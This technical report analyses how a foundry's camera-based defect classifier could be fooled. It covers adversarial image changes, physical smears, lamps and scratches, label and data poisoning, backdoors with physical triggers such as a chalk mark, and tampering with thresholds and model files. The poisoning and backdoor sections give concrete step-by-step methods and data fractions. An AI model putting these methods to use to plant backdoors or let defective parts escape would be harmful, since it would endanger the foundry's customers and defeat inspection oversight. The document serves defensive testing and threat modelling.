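Researchers describe evasion as a search problem. The attacker starts with a picture x of a casting whose true label is y, in this case "defective". The loss L is a number that grows as the model's answer gets more wrong. The perturbation set S(x) contains every altered picture that the threat model allows, and the attacker looks for the worst one in it:

maximise L(x′, y) over all x′ in S(x)

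If the station computes a defect score, the loss for a defective casting can be the negative of that score, so the attacker looks for the allowed picture with the lowest score. To get a good casting rejected, the attacker looks for the one with the highest score.

Someone with a rag can't choose the picture, only the smear. The station then takes the picture, which comes out a little differently each time because the casting lies differently, the lamp flickers and the camera adds noise. The physical version of the search therefore looks for an alteration a that works well on average over these conditions, c:

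maximise the average over c of L(picture of the casting with a under c, y), over all a in S

Suppose a casting passes if it scores below the operating threshold of 0.5, and an attacker compares two smears on it in five slightly different positions. Smear A scores 0.1 in the first position and 0.9 in the other four, an average of 0.74. Smear B scores 0.4 in all five. An attacker who tested only the first position would choose A, even though it fails in the other four, whereas one who averaged the scores would choose B, which passes in all five.

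### Why a pixel limit doesn't describe a casting

Most research on attacking inspection images uses this perturbation set:

S(x) = all pictures in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε

Brightness usually runs from 0 to 255, and a common choice for ε is 8/255, which lets each pixel become up to eight levels (about 3%) brighter or darker. The usual search method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats the gradient steps described earlier but brings any pixel that has changed by more than ε back within that limit.

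This set describes someone who edits the image file. They can brighten one pixel while darkening its neighbour, and can change the background as easily as the casting. Oil from a rag can do neither, but a smear that darkens a patch of metal from 150 to 90 changes those pixels by 60 levels, more than seven times the set's limit of eight. The set therefore leaves out most real smears, while including many patterns that a rag could not produce.

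Fine detail is also hard to apply by hand. If the foundry's picture is 1,280 pixels wide and covers 256 mm, each pixel covers 0.2 mm of the casting, or about 1.1 mm after the software shrinks the picture to 224 pixels wide. An office printer can print detail that fine on a label, but a fingertip covers roughly a hundred of the larger pixels.

A realistic set lists what each access level can physically do, with limits that an engineer can measure. For the foundry it might start like this:

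| Access | Alteration | What the attacker chooses | Example limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part | Scratches and marks | Position, length, direction | Five marks, each up to 30 mm long |
| Part | Oil or another coating | Position, size, thickness | One area up to 40 mm across, darkening the metal by at most half |
| Part | Label | Position and printed pattern | One label of 50 by 30 mm |
| Station | Lamp | Brightness, angle, colour | 50–120% of normal brightness, tilted by up to 15° |
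| Station | Lens | Dirt, scratches, focus | Anything a technician would take for wear |
| Station | Holder | Shift and tilt | Up to 5 mm and 3° |

An attacker with access to the parts can alter each casting differently. A tilted lamp or scratched lens affects every casting until somebody repairs it, so the attacker has to find one change that works on many defects. That change also affects images of good castings, and the resulting false rejects may reveal the attack.

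The threat model must also specify who should still be able to see the defect. Someone who fills a crack and paints over it hides it from people as well as from the camera. If the picture contains no trace of the crack, a better classifier won't find it, and the foundry would have to clean the castings first or use another kind of sensor. To check, the foundry can show the stored picture to an experienced inspector. If the inspector sees a crack in a casting that the station passed, the weakness is in the classifier.

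### Results from altered image files

The digital results look bad for the defender. In *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model*, Cao, Lin and Chen (2024) attacked five anomaly detectors on MVTec AD, a public collection of photographs of 15 kinds of object and texture, including leather and metal nuts. They measured the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen defective part scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. A perfect detector gets 100%, and a coin toss gets 50%. The detectors' averages ranged from 85.4% to 99.2% on clean pictures, and from 0% to 2.3% after changes of at most 2/255 per pixel. After the attack, a good part almost always scored higher than a defective one.

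Cao and colleagues also built a more robust detector, AdvRAD. It adds random noise to a picture and then removes it with a diffusion model, an image generator trained only on pictures of good parts. This tends to erase both the attacker's changes and any defect, so a large difference between the original picture and the repaired one indicates that the part is defective.

A later defence, *PatchGuard* (Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues, 2025), trains the detector on attacked pictures. It distorts small regions of good pictures to create artificial defects, attacks both the original and distorted pictures, and trains a network to find the distorted regions despite the attack. Khan and Krawczyk instead left the public network DINOv2 unchanged and added two defences. One scores several slightly shifted copies of each picture, and the other is a small network meant to undo the attacker's effect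 on DINOv2's descriptions.

All the attackers in this table were white-box, and all the scores are for MVTec AD:

| Detector | Attack | Clean AUROC | Attacked AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFA, tested by Cao and colleagues | PGD, 2/255 | 99.2% | 0.2% |
| AdvRAD | PGD, 2/255 | 93.9% | 81.1% |
| PatchCore, tested by Nafez and colleagues | PGD, 8/255, 1,000 steps | 99.1% | 3.9% |
| PatchGuard | PGD, 8/255, 1,000 steps | 88.1% | 71.1% |
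| DINOv2 with four good pictures, tested by Khan and Krawczyk | PGD, 8/255, 20 steps | 97.5% | 25.8% |
| The same detector with both defences | PGD, 8/255, 20 steps | 97.7% | 76.2% |

The rows aren't a ranking of the defences, because the attacks differ in strength. The same defence also gets different scores in different papers. When Khan and Krawczyk ran PatchGuard themselves, with only 20 steps, it got 92.7% on clean pictures and 68.3% under attack. Scores also vary widely between products, which the averages don't show. AdvRAD kept 85.9% on metal nuts but fell from 94.4% to 39.0% on pills.

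For the foundry, these results are upper bounds on the damage that faint patterns could do, because someone editing a file can choose any faint pattern that a printer or projector could produce, and many that it couldn't. The results don't limit the damage that a thick smear of oil could do, because the smear isn't a faint pattern.

AUROC doesn't measure the escape rate. Suppose good castings score 0.2 and defective ones 0.8, and an attack moves the good ones to 0.6 and the defective ones to 0.4. The AUROC falls from 100% to 0%, but with an operating threshold of 0.3, the station still rejects every defective casting, along with all the good ones. An attacker who wants escapes would alter only the defective castings. If their scores fell to 0.4 while the good ones stayed at 0.2, the AUROC would still be 100%, but every defective casting would pass at a threshold of 0.5.

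The defences would cause more ordinary mistakes on every shift, even when nobody is attacking the system. PatchGuard's clean score is 11 points below PatchCore's, and the attack it protects against needs access to the image file. Protecting the file is a better choice if the foundry can do it.

Cleaning up the pictures before classification is also risky. *Defending Against Adversarial AI Attacks on Machine Vision Systems*, a guest post on the blog of ISAGCA, an industrial cybersecurity alliance, recommends randomly compressing, cropping or slightly blurring each picture to disrupt an attacker's pattern. Cao and colleagues tested stronger cleaning by putting a diffusion model in front of CFA. With light cleaning, the AUROC was 93.2% on unattacked pictures but only 22.7% on attacked ones. The heaviest cleaning raised the score on attacked pictures to 49.6%, but lowered it to 63.0% on unattacked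 ones because it also removed defects. Slight blurring should do less harm, but a foundry that looks for hairline cracks would have to check.

### Attacks with real light, scratches and patches

Physical attacks have worked in other settings, though much less reliably. Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021), in *Optical Adversarial Attack*, used an ordinary projector to change how an image classifier saw real objects without touching them. Their method, OPAD, first measures how each point of the object responds to the projector:

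camera picture = surface response × projected light + background light

The perturbation set then contains only patterns that the projector can produce, since no projector pixel can be darker than off or brighter than full power. This is a good example to follow when specifying what an attacker could do with a lamp. The restriction also mattered in practice. When the researchers tried to make a classifier mistake a book for each of 15 other things, OPAD succeeded ten times, while an earlier method with a cruder correction for the projector succeeded three times.

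In the main experiment, 31 of 64 attacks worked, including all 16 on a cardigan but only four of 16 on a mug and three of 16 on a teddy bear. Gnanasambandam and colleagues explain that the projector can change little on reflective surfaces or where pixels are already near full brightness, while rough surfaces are easier to attack. A rough, freshly cast surface might therefore be more vulnerable than a polished one, although the researchers also fooled a classifier with a metal stop sign. They conclude that such an attack can't be made unnoticeable, because the light has to be strong enough to make up for losses on the way to the camera.

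A hood over the foundry's station would block light from a projector across the room, but someone who can open the hood could put a small projector inside. As a defence, Gnanasambandam and colleagues suggest constantly lighting the object with a known pattern. The station could then check that the pattern in each picture is the expected one.

*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes SLASH, an attack that uses scratches on a camera's lens or protective cover. When a bright, compact light such as a headlight hits the scratch, a streak appears across the picture. SLASH targets models that estimate how far away a car is, and the streak changes that estimate. Classifying castings is a different task.

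The attacker can't adjust the scratch afterwards, so He and colleagues looked for scratches that work on average over a whole sequence of pictures:

choose the scratches that minimise (loss in picture 1 + … + loss in picture N) ÷ N

In outdoor tests, scratches engraved in acrylic and glass camera covers led one model to estimate that a car about 20 m away was roughly 26 m away. With the car's lights off, the same kind of cover changed the average estimates by less than 2%. The attack also depends on the viewing angle and distance. On unseen scenes and vehicles in a similar position, the scratches kept between 24% and 92% of their effect, depending on the model and the conditions.

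Diffuse light produces only weak streaks, so a foundry station with a large, soft light source should be less exposed than one with bare LEDs and shiny castings. But an escape rate can't be calculated from an error in metres. He and colleagues also found that models that detect whole objects resisted the streaks better than models that estimate a distance for every pixel. An inspection classifier could be more or less sensitive than either.

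**Printed patches.** ISAGCA reports that a framework called MAGIC fooled detectors in real factory scenes, but the original paper describes street scenes. In *MAGIC*, Xing, Chung and colleagues (2024) had AI agents design printed pictures that a detector would mistake for a stop sign, and choose where to put them. In digital tests on six pictures from car-mounted cameras, between 79% and 91% of the patches worked, averaged over three detectors. The researchers also put up printed patches at a bus stop and beside a college road. Their examples from these physical tests show individual successes, generally with lower confidence than in the digital tests, but don't give a success rate.

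MAGIC also shows how much feedback helps an attacker. Without information from the detector, an agent's first attempts worked only about 3% of the time in one scene. The rate rose to 45% when another agent checked the detector's response and suggested changes, and to 81% when the agents also planned the position. A casting supplier who never learns the station's decisions would be much closer to the 3% case.

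In MAGIC, Xing and colleagues made detectors detect something that wasn't there. At the foundry, this resembles adding a fake defect to a good casting, which causes a false reject. MAGIC provides no evidence about whether an attacker could cause an escape, which requires making the station miss a real crack.

The supermarket check-out may be the closest setting to a factory station. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) describes research on a single printed patch meant to fool automatic check-outs that recognise many different products. Like a factory camera, a check-out camera captures objects that people place in front of it, but the system has to recognise products rather than find small flaws in them.

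None of the experiments with OPAD, SLASH or MAGIC used a setup like a fixed, enclosed inspection station with controlled light. The three studies on inspection data altered their images digitally, and Khan and Krawczyk leave physical attacks to future work. So there is good evidence that inspection models are fragile and that physical attacks are possible, but very little evidence about how often a physical attack on an inspection station would succeed.

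### Does a fixed, enclosed station help the attacker?

A fixed inspection station may make physical attacks easier. On a street, changes in distance, angle and weather can each spoil a carefully designed pattern. A good holder puts every casting in nearly the same place under the same lamp, so the attacker has fewer conditions to design for. An alteration that works once may therefore work on later castings too.

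Khan and Krawczyk's experiments support part of this argument. One of their defences scores eight copies of a picture, seven of them shifted by up to seven pixels in each direction, and takes the median score for each area. If the picture covered 256 mm, seven pixels would be about 4 mm. This defence alone raised the AUROC under attack from 25.8% to 53.7%. Small shifts therefore disrupted a pattern that the attacker had calculated for one exact position, but the detector still did little better than chance.

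The attacker can also plan for such shifts. Khan and Krawczyk tested this by averaging the gradient over ten random shifts, as in the physical formula. Against both defences together, this attack reduced the AUROC to 67.1%, compared with 76.2% for the ordinary attack. A holder with a few millimetres of play would therefore be a weak defence and would probably make ordinary inspection worse.

But a fixed station also leaves less room to hide a pattern. Xing and colleagues could place patches where people expect advertisements. Inside the station, almost everything in view is the casting or the holder, and comparing the view with an old picture would reveal any new object in the background. *IAP* (2025) notes that people easily notice many earlier patches, and proposes a way to make patches much less visible. Even an invisible pattern needs a printed surface, though, and if the foundry's castings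 never carry labels, a label is reason enough to set a casting aside.

Which attacks work also depends on how the detector scores a part. The one that Khan and Krawczyk attacked uses the most unusual 1% of the patches in the picture, or about ten patches. A strange mark beside the crack does little to lower the scores of the cracked patches, and may add high scores of its own. To get the casting through, the attacker has to make the cracked area look like ordinary metal. A pattern elsewhere in the picture may work better against a classifier that scores the whole picture at once.

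The same rule makes false rejects easy to cause. Ten unusual patches, only 1% of the picture, are enough to raise the score of a good casting. An attacker who knows nothing about the model might manage this with a few fingerprints.

The fixed geometry probably helps an attacker most with crude attacks that affect the whole picture or cover the defect, such as a badly placed lamp or oil over a crack. It helps less with patterns like those in the research papers, because there are few places to put them. This judgement is based on how the systems work, and a test on the actual station could easily overturn it.

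### Dirt, wear and ageing lamps

Ordinary faults can cause the same errors as an attack, and sometimes just as large. In *RobustDefect-LLM*, Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya (2026) degraded pictures of steel surfaces without any attacker in mind. Their classifier's accuracy fell from 99.26% on clean pictures to 87.78% with mild combined degradation, and below 40% with stronger degradation. The dataset has six kinds of defect but no defect-free steel, so in these errors the classifier mistook one defect for another rather than passing a defective part as good.

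Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya's system sends a picture to a person if the model's confidence is below 90% or its top two answers are too close together. This catches some errors whatever their cause, but even on clean test pictures, the system decided only 12% of cases automatically. At that rate, people at the foundry would have to check more than 12,600 castings a shift. An attacker who can lower the defect score far enough may also avoid review by producing a confident "good" verdict.

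Engineers already test many stations with dimmer light, blurred pictures and added noise. These corruption tests also cover an attack if the attacker can adjust only a few things and the engineers have tried the full range of each, including combinations. For example, eight levels of lamp brightness, five lamp angles and five holder positions make 200 combinations. Testing them all with 49 defective castings takes 9,800 passes, or less than five and a half hours at the foundry's normal speed. If no combination causes extra escapes, and the steps are small enough, it makes little difference whether the lamp dims with age or an employee dims it deliberately.

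The range of lighting tested has to include changes a person could make deliberately. A lamp may lose a fifth of its brightness over several years, but someone with a screwdriver can remove half the light in one night and misdirect the rest. The laboratory station described earlier coped with light changes of 20%, but its owners would need to test a much wider range before they could say it copes with tampering.

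Random tests are much weaker when an alteration can take many positions and shapes. He and colleagues compared their chosen scratches with random ones in digital tests. For one model at night, random scratches changed the estimated distance by about 3% on average, while the chosen scratches made cars appear 32% closer. A tester who used only random scratches would have underestimated the attack by a factor of about ten. Finding the chosen scratches took little computation, as the search described two scratches with four numbers and was limited to 100 evaluations.

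The foundry has the same problem with oil. Suppose that only one in 1,000 possible smears hides a particular crack. If a tester tries 50 random smears, the chance of finding one that works is:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

The tester would need to try about 3,000 random smears for a 95% chance of finding one that works. It is much quicker to search on a copy of the model, starting with smears near the crack, and then try the best few on the real casting.

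The timing and location of a problem can help tell an attack from a fault afterwards. A lamp usually fades slowly, and the fading affects every casting. Oil that appears only over cracks, and only on castings from one supplier, is much harder to explain by chance. The crew can also send a known defective casting through the station at irregular times during the shift. This would reveal many accidental or deliberate problems with the lamp, lens or holder, but it can't reveal oil on other castings.

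### A test with real castings

ISAGCA proposes printing known attack patterns, attaching them to representative parts, and sending them through the line with different lighting, camera angles, conveyor speeds and part positions. This is a sensible start, and it tests the whole station instead of only the model. But patterns designed for another model may fail even if this station is vulnerable, so the test should also include alterations developed for the station's own model and crude ones such as oil and bad lighting.

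The defective castings should have real cracks and holes of different sizes, including some that the station only just detects. For the foundry, the test could run like this:

1. The tester sends 50 defective and 50 good castings through the station ten times each, with nothing altered. These 1,000 passes take 33 minutes and show how much the scores vary on their own. Suppose that the station reliably rejects 49 of the defective castings.
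2. The tester develops alterations on 25 of the 49, within the limits in the perturbation set, and keeps the other 24 for the final test.
3. Each of the 24 castings goes through ten times with its alteration, at the production threshold.
4. The tester repeats this with alterations of the same kind and size in random places. If random oil works as well as carefully placed oil, the foundry has an ordinary cleanliness problem and the attacker needs no skill.
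5. The good castings get the same treatment, because an alteration that also causes hundreds of false rejects would be hard to hide.
6. The tester cleans all the castings, restores the station and repeats the first step. If the original verdicts don't return, something else changed during the test.
7. An inspector who doesn't know the results looks at the stored pictures and marks every defect that is still visible.

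For lamp, lens and holder attacks, the tester should choose one setting using the first 25 castings and keep it for the other 24, as a real saboteur would have to. A supplier can adjust the oil on each casting separately, so a tester playing the supplier may too, as long as the number of tries matches the threat model.

The main result is the number of test castings the classifier accepts. Running each casting ten times shows how reliably the alteration works. If the classifier accepts an altered casting in six of ten runs, a supplier who ships 40 such castings can expect about 24 to get through. The ten runs don't count as ten separate castings, though. If the classifier never accepts any of the 24 test castings, the true success rate on similar castings could still be as high as about 12%. Only testing more defective castings can narrow that range, so the foundry should start saving them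 well before the test.

The tester should number every casting, run the test outside production and count all the castings back afterwards, because a successful test leaves defective castings that the station has approved and that could otherwise be shipped to customers.

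## Can the classifier be corrupted before it reaches the line?

A tester sends altered castings through the station after the model is finished, but someone who helped build the model could have planted an error months earlier and might never need to touch a casting. Keeping the classifier offline hardly limits this attacker, because most of the work on a model happens on other computers.

### From download to retraining

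An integrator usually downloads a pretrained network, which already recognises everyday objects, and fine-tunes it on the foundry's pictures. In a survey by Grosse and colleagues, 48.1% of practitioners said they fine-tune third-party models. The station's camera takes the pictures, and operators or a contractor label them. After training, the integrator exports the model to a compact format for the inspection computer, and a technician brings it to the foundry on a drive. A few months later, the integrator repeats the process with new pictures and labels.

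| Step | Who has supply access | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network | Its publisher and the website that hosts it | The parameters, or code hidden in the download |
| Collecting images | Whoever chooses the castings or keeps the archive | Which castings appear, marks on them, the pictures |
| Labelling | Operators, a labelling contractor | The type of defect, its outline, whether it has a label at all |
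| Training | The integrator's engineers, a rented cloud service | Anything the model learns |
| Export | The integrator's engineers | Parameters, threshold, order of the categories |
| Transfer | The technician, or anyone who gets hold of the drive | The whole file |
| Retraining | All of these people again | The same things, a little at a time |

Some of these changes are easy to catch. For example, a settings file specifies which of the model's outputs means "defective". Swapping two words in that file would reverse every verdict, but running a handful of test castings would reveal the swap. Hidden behaviour in a pretrained network is much harder to find.

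Researchers have repeatedly found malware in models on Hugging Face, a popular website for sharing them. Malware attacks the computer that opens the file, so these finds are not evidence of networks trained to miss defects. The foundry has to consider both threats. Using a file format that stores only numbers, with no program code, removes much of the malware risk.

### Wrong labels do more damage than altered pictures

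The most relevant experiment for a factory is in *Poisoning Object Detection Models for Surface Defect Inspection in Steel Manufacturing*, by researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), the Finnish research centre VTT and the company PREDICT. They used images from steel manufacturing to train a popular object detection model, which draws a box around each defect and identifies its type. They then compared image poisoning, which alters the training images, with label poisoning, which alters the annotations.

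The attacker wanted the model to misjudge how critical a defect was, get its size wrong, or miss it. Someone who controls the labels could try to cause these errors by relabelling a critical defect as minor, drawing its box too small, or deleting the box. Label poisoning caused significant errors in size and criticality with less than 12% of the training data altered. Image poisoning had little effect on accuracy even with more than half of the samples in a class altered.

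The two percentages have different bases, so the contrast may be smaller than it looks. In a training set of 5,000 pictures with 250 defects, 12% of the data is 600 pictures, while half of the defect class is 125. The main result is also weaker evidence about missed defects, the error that would cost the foundry most, because it concerns size and criticality.

Wrong sizes can still cause escapes. The Bosch station, for example, would pass a 30-pixel mark if it measured the mark as 27 pixels, which is within its limit. A model could learn this error from a labeller who drew every box 10% too small. Around a 30-pixel mark, each edge of the box would be only 1.5 pixels out of place, which few people would notice.

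Labels probably matter more than pictures, because training adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs match the labels. A cracked casting labelled "good" teaches the model that a crack is acceptable. If the attacker alters the picture but leaves the label correct, the model can still learn from the crack and ignore the alteration. Spam filters have the same weakness. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes research in which relabelling a small fraction of spam as legitimate significantly reduced detection.

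A study of laser welding is more directly comparable. In *An illumination based backdoor attack against crack detection systems*, Huo, Schmies and colleagues (2025) tried to make a classifier miss cracks whenever a spot of light appeared in the picture. They added the spot to some training pictures of cracks and relabelled them "no crack". Altering 2% of the training set made the classifier miss 94% of crack pictures that contained the spot.

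They then added the spot only to crack-free pictures, whose labels stayed correct. This worked poorly at first, probably because the classifier could rely on more obvious features. The researchers had to change the contrast of the altered pictures to make those features harder to learn. Even then, they had to alter half of the crack-free pictures, or 40% of the whole training set, to reach 95%. The attacker who could change labels needed only a twentieth as many altered pictures.

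Correctly labelled pictures can do more harm when the attacker designs them for one target. Shafahi, Huang and Najibi (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, found that a single altered picture could control a classifier's answer when the victim had started from a pretrained network. The attack took about 50 altered pictures when the victim trained the whole network. *MetaPoison* (2020) explains that the single-picture method works because, after fine-tuning, the model can't distinguish the altered picture from the target, so it gives both the same label.

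*MetaPoison* later made such an attack work on networks trained from scratch. The attacker has to solve one optimisation problem inside another:

choose the altered pictures that minimise the attacker's loss on the target,
given the parameters that minimise the victim's training loss on all the pictures

At the foundry, the attacker would need to know in advance how the target casting will look to the camera, and it looks slightly different on each pass. This makes the attack less practical than mislabelling, but a label audit wouldn't find it because every label is correct.

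### Backdoors and what could set one off

BSI, Germany's federal office for information security, uses a yellow sticky note as the trigger in its illustration of a backdoor. At the foundry, a backdoor could work like this:

1. The attacker chooses a trigger, such as a short chalk mark.
2. A labelling contractor adds pictures of cracked castings with that mark to the training set and labels them "good".
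3. The integrator trains the model, which learns that the mark outweighs a crack.
4. The foundry tests the model on ordinary castings and finds nothing wrong.
5. Months later, a parts handler puts the same mark on cracked castings that have to pass.

The model learns both behaviours because its training minimises the sum of two errors:

total error = error on ordinary pictures with their true labels + error on pictures with the trigger, labelled "good"

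Nothing in this sum makes the model worse at ordinary inspection, so a good test result is no evidence against a backdoor.

A trigger could be anything the camera sees reliably. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) argue that a practical trigger has to be visible and work at different sizes, viewing angles and positions. Their trigger was an ordinary mug, photographed from several angles. In one preliminary test, they trained models with a patterned patch that always appeared in the top-left corner. When they tried the patch at 144 positions across the picture, it worked only about 4% of the time on average.

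The holder makes an attack at the foundry easier because it puts every casting in nearly the same place, at the same distance from the camera. A dab of marking paint, a sticker or a washer left in the holder would look much the same in every image. If staff already mark castings with chalk or paint, one more mark would hardly attract attention.

CEA-List reports that when it placed an object on a metal plate as a physical trigger in the laboratory, its model failed to detect a real defect in more than 80% of cases, compared with more than 90% when the researchers added the trigger digitally. The physical attack is harder because the object and the defect interact and change the signal together. The system used vibration sensors, so the attack's success rate doesn't carry over to a camera.

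The welding experiment did use pictures, but Huo and colleagues simulated the light in software. Their spot was large, at 38 pixels across in a picture 64 pixels high, and it raised the brightness at its centre by 170 levels out of 255. Glare like that could hide a crack without a backdoor, so a fair test would also show the same pictures to an unpoisoned model. With the spot in a corner, the attack's success rate fell to between 46% and 67%.

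The 94% is also a share of video frames, not welds. In the example that Huo and colleagues plotted, the poisoned model still raised the alarm, but 122 frames late, or about a sixth of a second. A station that rejected a weld after any single alarm would still have caught that crack. The Bosch station takes 36 frames of each needle, so it has some of the same protection. The trigger would have to work in every frame that shows the defect, whereas the foundry's attacker has to fool the classifier on only one picture.

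### How much of the training data does an attacker need?

The welding result suggests that a backdoor needs very little data, but a study of military vehicles suggests that it may need much more. In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) collected 1,456 pictures of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They added a small colourful patch to some of the training pictures and labelled everything in them as military trucks. Even with 20% of the pictures poisoned, the patch caused the model to misclassify in at most 10% of cases.

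At 40%, the attack worked up to 52% of the time, but the model became visibly worse. Its F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, fell from 94.2% to 71.5%. The patch may not have caused many of these successes, because the models often misclassified clean pictures at a similar or higher rate. The researchers doubt the attack is practical, since it takes trial and error that an attacker would probably have no chance to do.

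Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PoiCGAN*, report much more success with industrial images. They attacked federated learning, in which several sites train a shared model without exchanging pictures. Each site trains a copy on its own data, and a central server combines the copies, in the simplest case by averaging them:

shared model = (model from site 1 + … + model from site n) ÷ n

The study simulated 20 sites, eight of them under the attacker's control. From round 50 of 200, those eight trained only on poisoned pictures, which resembled one category but were labelled as another. The shared model then gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer in 84% of cases, averaged over steel defects, power-line faults and surface textures. Overall accuracy fell by less than nine percentage points. Three defences reduced the average success rate to 67%. All the steel pictures showed defects, so in that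 test the attack made the model mistake one type of defect for another, not pass defective steel as sound.

| Study | Attacker's share of the training data | How often the attack worked |
|---|---|---|
| Huo and colleagues, labels changed | 2% | 94% |
| Huo and colleagues, labels correct | 40% | 95% |
| Liezenga and colleagues | 20% | 5–10% |
| Liezenga and colleagues | 40% | 35–52% |
| *PoiCGAN* | All the data at 40% of the sites | 84% on average |

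The findings of the military and federated studies conflict less than their success rates suggest, because the attacker in each needed about 40% to do serious damage. At a single foundry, few people other than the integrator or its labelling contractor control that much.

The welding study is the exception, and its setting is also the most like the foundry's. It had two categories, a fixed camera and a large trigger in a constant position, whereas the military pictures came from many sources and had small patches. The foundry should not assume from the military result that an attacker would need to poison 40% of its data.

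Federated learning makes the most sense for a manufacturer with several plants that make similar parts, or for a vendor whose customers won't share pictures. It is unlikely at an offline station because someone would have to carry 200 rounds of updates back and forth on a drive. The integrator is more likely to pool image archives from several customers and train one model for all of them. Someone at another company could then poison the foundry's model without visiting the foundry. The foundry can ask the integrator whose pictures and labels went into the model, and put the answer in the contract.

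### The operator's override button

Suppose the station lets an operator override a rejected casting to "good", and the integrator uses these decisions as labels for retraining. The retraining set has 5,000 pictures, 250 of which show defects. An operator who wants escapes overrides 30 of those defects:

30 ÷ 5,000 = 0.6% of the training set
30 ÷ 250 = 12% of the defects

The second figure describes the attack better, because the model learns what a defect looks like from only 250 pictures. It isn't comparable to the 12% in the steel study, which is a share of all the training data, so that study doesn't show that 30 wrong labels are enough. The effect depends mainly on which 30 the operator picks.

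An attacker would concentrate on one type of defect because, for pictures that look nearly alike, a classifier's score tends towards the share of them labelled "defective". If all 250 defects looked alike, relabelling 30 of them as not defective would leave a score of about 220 ÷ 250 = 0.88, and the station would still reject them at a threshold of 0.5. But if only 40 of the pictures showed the same kind of hairline crack and the operator relabelled 30 of those, the score for that crack would fall to about 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25, and the station would start to pass it. Real pictures vary more than this, so these scores are only illustrative.

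These overrides would be hard to spot by counting. The station falsely rejects 141 good castings a shift, and operators should override each of those rejections. An operator who also dishonestly overrode the rejection of one cracked casting per shift would reach the 30 needed in 30 shifts, and only one override in every 142 would be dishonest.

Honest operators bias the model in the same direction. They see only the castings that the station rejected, so their corrections can only change "defective" to "good". If the integrator also treats every uncorrected verdict as a true label, the six defective castings that the station passes each shift enter the archive as good ones. That adds 180 mislabelled castings in 30 shifts without an attacker.

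An anomaly detector has no defect labels to change, but the attacker can add pictures of defective castings to the training pictures of good ones. HVM Catapult's *Trustworthy AI adoption* (2026) describes a British project to inspect woven composite fabrics. Because labelled defects are scarce, the project is considering only anomaly detectors, specifically PatchCore. Like the detector that Khan and Krawczyk attacked, PatchCore relies on a memory bank of good parts, so if the bank contains a crack, a similar crack gets a low anomaly score. PatchCore thins out the bank to save memory, but it keeps image areas that cover the full range of the training pictures, so an unusual area is likely to stay.

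The 30 pictures could also raise the threshold if the foundry sets it at the mean of the good scores plus two standard deviations. Suppose good castings average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, which gives a threshold of 0.30. Adding 30 cracked castings that each score 0.80 to 4,750 good ones raises the threshold to about 0.34, so faint defects that score between 0.30 and 0.34 would pass.

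### Checks for the test plan

A second person should confirm every override before it becomes a label, without seeing who made it or why. If 180 of the pictures in the retraining set came from overrides, checking them all takes half an hour at ten seconds each. A random audit is much less efficient. Checking 200 of the 4,780 pictures now labelled "good" would find at least one of the 30 bad labels about 72% of the time, while checking just 20 of the 180 overrides would do so about 98% of the time.

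Where the labels include boxes, the auditor can redraw 50 of them and compare their average size with that of the originals. Honest labellers draw some boxes too large and others too small, so their errors mostly cancel. If individual boxes vary by about 5%, the average should be accurate to within about 1.4%, and boxes that are consistently 10% too small would stand out.

**Held-out set.** The foundry also needs defective castings that the labeller never sees and that stay out of the training set. Suppose it has 50, including eight with the hairline crack, and the retrained model misses those eight and one other. Its true recall is 41 ÷ 50 = 82%. If the dishonest operator had also labelled the test pictures, the eight cracked castings would count as good ones that the station correctly passed. Measured recall would be 41 ÷ 42 = 98%, the same as before the attack.

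The results should be broken down by defect type and compared with the previous model's. If the new model misses defective castings that the old one caught, the misses need to be explained before it goes on the line, even if its overall recall has improved. The set has to include every type of defect that matters, because it can't reveal an attack on a type it doesn't contain.

**Triggers.** Testing on a held-out set of ordinary castings won't reveal a backdoor, so the tester should repeat the test with chalk, paint, stickers and anything else people might plausibly leave on a casting or in the holder. Running the same pictures through an older model, or one trained on different data, helps distinguish a backdoor from a mark that just covers the defect. The tester can't try every trigger, so a clean result rules out only the triggers tested.

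Looking through the training pictures may be more productive. Liezenga and colleagues assume that nobody inspects very large public datasets by hand, but one person could look at the foundry's 5,000 pictures, at five seconds each, in about seven hours. A mark that appears mainly on castings labelled "good" despite a visible crack deserves a closer look.

Software can help with this search, though not reliably. Liezenga and colleagues' detector looks for areas that a network trained on ordinary photographs fails to reproduce. Its AUROC on their vehicle pictures was 94%, compared with 54%, barely better than chance, for PaDiM, a method from industrial inspection. But their patch was a colourful printed pattern, and a chalk mark on a casting would be much less conspicuous.

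The integrator can protect an approved model during transfer with a digital signature. It computes a hash of the file and signs the hash with a secret key, and the station checks the signature with the matching public key before installing the file. A plain hash on the same drive would not stop an attacker, who could replace both the model and the hash. Checking the signature at every start would also help detect a model that was replaced after installation.

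The signature should cover the whole package: the model, preprocessing settings, threshold, inspection rules, category order and version number. Otherwise an attacker could change the threshold without touching the signed model, or reinstall an old model with a known weakness. An engineer can test this on a spare computer by checking that it refuses to install both a copy of the package with one number changed and an older package with a valid signature.

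A signature shows who approved a file, but a poisoned model can still have a valid signature. The integrator should sign a model only after it has passed the label audit and the foundry's held-out test, and should keep the secret key away from the computer that trains the model. The signature offers no protection against an engineer who can both train the model and sign it alone.

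## What can someone do from inside the inspection computer?

A signature protects the model package on its way to the station, but a technician with the administrator password can switch off the program that checks the signature. An operator can change the tolerances or the part type without that password if the screen allows it. The table lists seven things that people with operator or maintenance access could change after the camera has taken its picture. A reference casting is a casting in known condition that the foundry keeps for testing.

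| Point of change | What the person could achieve | Skill needed | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image file | Escapes of chosen castings | Programming | A random number shown to the camera |
| Preprocessing settings | Escapes of defects in one area | Low | Reference castings with defects in different places |
| Operating threshold | More escapes or more false rejects | Very low | Borderline reference castings |
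| Product settings | Escapes of small defects, or a stopped line | Very low | The work order for that shift |
| Model file | Escapes of one kind of defect | Low to reinstall an old model, high to build a new one | A hash computed on another computer |
| PLC signal | Escapes, or a stopped line | Some knowledge of the line | Where a reference casting lands |
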